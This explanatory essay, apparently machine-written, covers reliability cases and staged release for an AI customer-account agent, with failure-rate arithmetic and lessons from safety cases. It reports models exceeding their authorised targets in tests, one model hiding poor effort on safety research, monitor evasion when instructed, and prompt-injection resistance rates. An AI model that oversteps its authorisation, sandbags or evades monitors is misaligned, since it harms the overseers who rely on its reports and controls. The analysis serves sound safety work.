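| Wider release | 20,000 | 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Full release | 200,000 | 3 million | below 1 in 1 million | 2 |

Use grows a hundredfold from the pilot to full release, but at every stage the evidence is consistent with at most two failures a day. If each wrong change costs the phone company at most $50, the company risks about $100 a day at each stage. If it went straight from the tests to full release, it could face 200 failures a day.

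A request counts toward the clean record only if somebody or something has checked it. At one minute per request, checking takes 500 hours for the pilot and 50,000 hours for the full release. If staff check a random tenth of requests, the record grows a tenth as fast. Waiting for complaints takes less work but is unreliable, since a customer who receives an extra $50 may not mention it.

The developer should decide in advance what happens after a failure. The plan could allow one or two failures in a longer run, as with the tests before release, so that a good agent isn't rejected because of bad luck. For the pilot, one failure in about 47,000 requests supports the same claim as none in 30,000. If the developer changes the agent to fix the cause of a failure, the count of requests starts again from zero.

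Any other update that could affect the agent's behaviour also restarts the count, which limits how strong a claim can become. If the agent stays at 2,000 requests a day and gets a new model every month, no version can complete more than about 60,000 requests, so the strongest possible claim is about 1 in 20,000.

Some evidence from the old version still applies to the new one. The developer can run the new version on saved requests, as long as nobody used them to train it, and can reuse the checker and the list of past failures. The developer can also add the old version's failure rate to the reference class. The permission system's record applies only partly because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a safety system's chance of success depends on the situations that the machine-learning part creates. The new version may send the permission system requests that the old one never sent, so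 the developer should compare the two versions' requests before relying on the old record.

### Failures that allow no second try

Staged release works well for wrong addresses and mistaken credits because these errors are fairly frequent and staff can undo them. The developer can learn what to fix from the first few, which cause little harm.

Staged release works much less well for a failure that is rare and irreversible. Suppose the agent publishes every customer's personal data once in every 10 million requests, on average. The first two stages cover 330,000 requests, so there is only a 3% chance of seeing this failure before full release. After that, it would happen about once every 50 days, and even the first occurrence would be a disaster.

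More testing can't solve this problem. At full use, the agent handles 200,000 requests a day, or about 365 million in five years. To claim less than a 1% chance of such a leak in that time, the developer would need to test about 110 billion requests without one, which would take 1,500 years at the same rate.

Small stages may also lack the conditions that cause the failure. An agent with access to 1% of accounts can't leak all of them. A model that behaves well because staff are watching every request may behave differently when they stop. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applied to a single company. A commenter on *Irretrievability* restates it in terms of control theory, the engineering of systems that correct their own errors, saying that people must be able to detect and correct a problem faster than it grows.

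Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which were visible failures well short of catastrophe, and developers responded. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by one of these incidents, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that trial and error can reduce a known failure. But even 100 cases without a failure would rule out only rates above 3%, and GPT-6 Astra later turned out to have a different fault, the hidden poor effort on safety research. In the discussion of *A non-review*, one commenter warns against trying to drive measured failures to zero, because lower numbers will look like progress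 even if the underlying problem remains.

A developer therefore has to deal with irreversible failures mainly through design. Pan and colleagues recommend requiring human confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in use. The phone company can also make some actions reversible, for instance by holding payments for a day or keeping closed accounts for a month. It can limit how many records the agent may read in an hour, so that any leak stays small.

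General protections like these also help against failures that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues make the same point about the Shuttle. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the orbiter in flight to look for damage from foam, and this also protected the crew against damage from micrometeoroids. A fix for one known scenario would not have done so. For the account agent, a limit on reading records protects against many kinds of leak, including those that an instruction not to answer one trick question would not prevent.

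The developer should next check whether the agent can edit the backups, the activity log or its own permissions. If it can, one mistake could destroy the means of recovery, as happened with Viking 1. The developer should prevent the agent from changing any of these, and test them by deliberately causing failures.

### Writing the case down

Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a reliability case before they give a system more autonomy. A reliability case sets out the claim, the evidence and the limits under fixed headings. In their example, which covers California's self-driving test data, they specify that a disengagement isn't a crash and warn against adding the two together. The table applies their headings to the account agent and to what OpenAI has published about GPT-6 Astra.

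| Heading | Account agent | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Address changes, tariff changes and credits up to $50 | Many uses, including filling in forms and updating customer records |
| Operating conditions | Logged-in customers of one phone company, writing in English | Vary by test; many tests leave out the safeguards of the public product |
| Failure | A change that the customer or the rules didn't allow | In the main content tests, a response or action that OpenAI's policies disallow |
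| Measure | Wrong changes per request | Share of safe responses, share of attacks resisted, comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tests | 3,000 random requests, plus accelerated tests | Difficult real conversations, attacks by people and programs, simulated coding tasks |
| Monitoring | Staff or a program checks every request | Automatic monitoring whenever the released model uses tools |
| Limits and renewal | List of untested conditions; new tests after each update | Warnings about difficult test cases and awareness of being tested; a dated list of changes |

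OpenAI covers most of the headings, and some of its definitions are precise. In one test, an automated attacker has a fixed number of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A claim about misuse should specify the attacker's effort in this way. OpenAI also corrected some published health scores after finding an error in how it had set up the test.

The main missing figure is the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives only comparisons with the previous model, and the error rates in the company's tests of difficult conversations don't represent average use.

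The published figures on attacks need similar care. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of malicious instructions hidden in places such as web pages or files, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. That cuts the attack success rate by a factor of 18. But an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI can't be expected to test every company's use of a general-purpose model. The phone company, or the developer who builds the account agent, knows the tasks and has to run the 3,000 tests. OpenAI could still help by publishing failure rates from several typical uses, which would give those developers a better reference class.

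When a product changes, the model's publisher also has to say what its evidence covers. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra document about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Dots are a new configuration by the standard of Pan and colleagues, because an always-on agent has different tools, permissions and memory from one that answers single requests.

Monitors can also miss failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. OpenAI also found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, so the evasion result isn't evidence that it evades monitors in normal use. A developer who relies on a monitor to count failures should measure how many it misses by planting known failures, and repeat the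 measurement for each new model.

### The danger of one-sided argument

Several industries already use a similar document called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators of British offshore platforms submit safety cases to a regulator. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have them too. A reliability case estimates how often a system fails, whereas a safety case can also include an argument that a failure would do little harm, for example because staff can undo it.

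The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its builders and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case that failed to deal with the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, and the contractor had handed over the safety case with some hazards still unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

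One accident can't show that safety cases do more harm than good, because nobody investigates the cases that prevented accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted in 2011 that there had been little careful study of whether safety cases work. She argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" and make them shorter, so that the people who operate the system would read them. Some engineers list the doubts about each claim beside it, and for each doubt they either give the evidence that resolves it or admit that there is none.

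The developer could pay an outside team to try to make the account agent change an account wrongly, and then publish the team's findings. The team needs access to the real agent and shouldn't lose money if the release is late. Because a critic can always raise another doubt, the developer and the phone company should also agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the claim. For the pilot, they could set the threshold at six wrong changes in one day. If the agent really failed only once in 1,000 requests, six or more wrong changes would occur on less than 2% of days.
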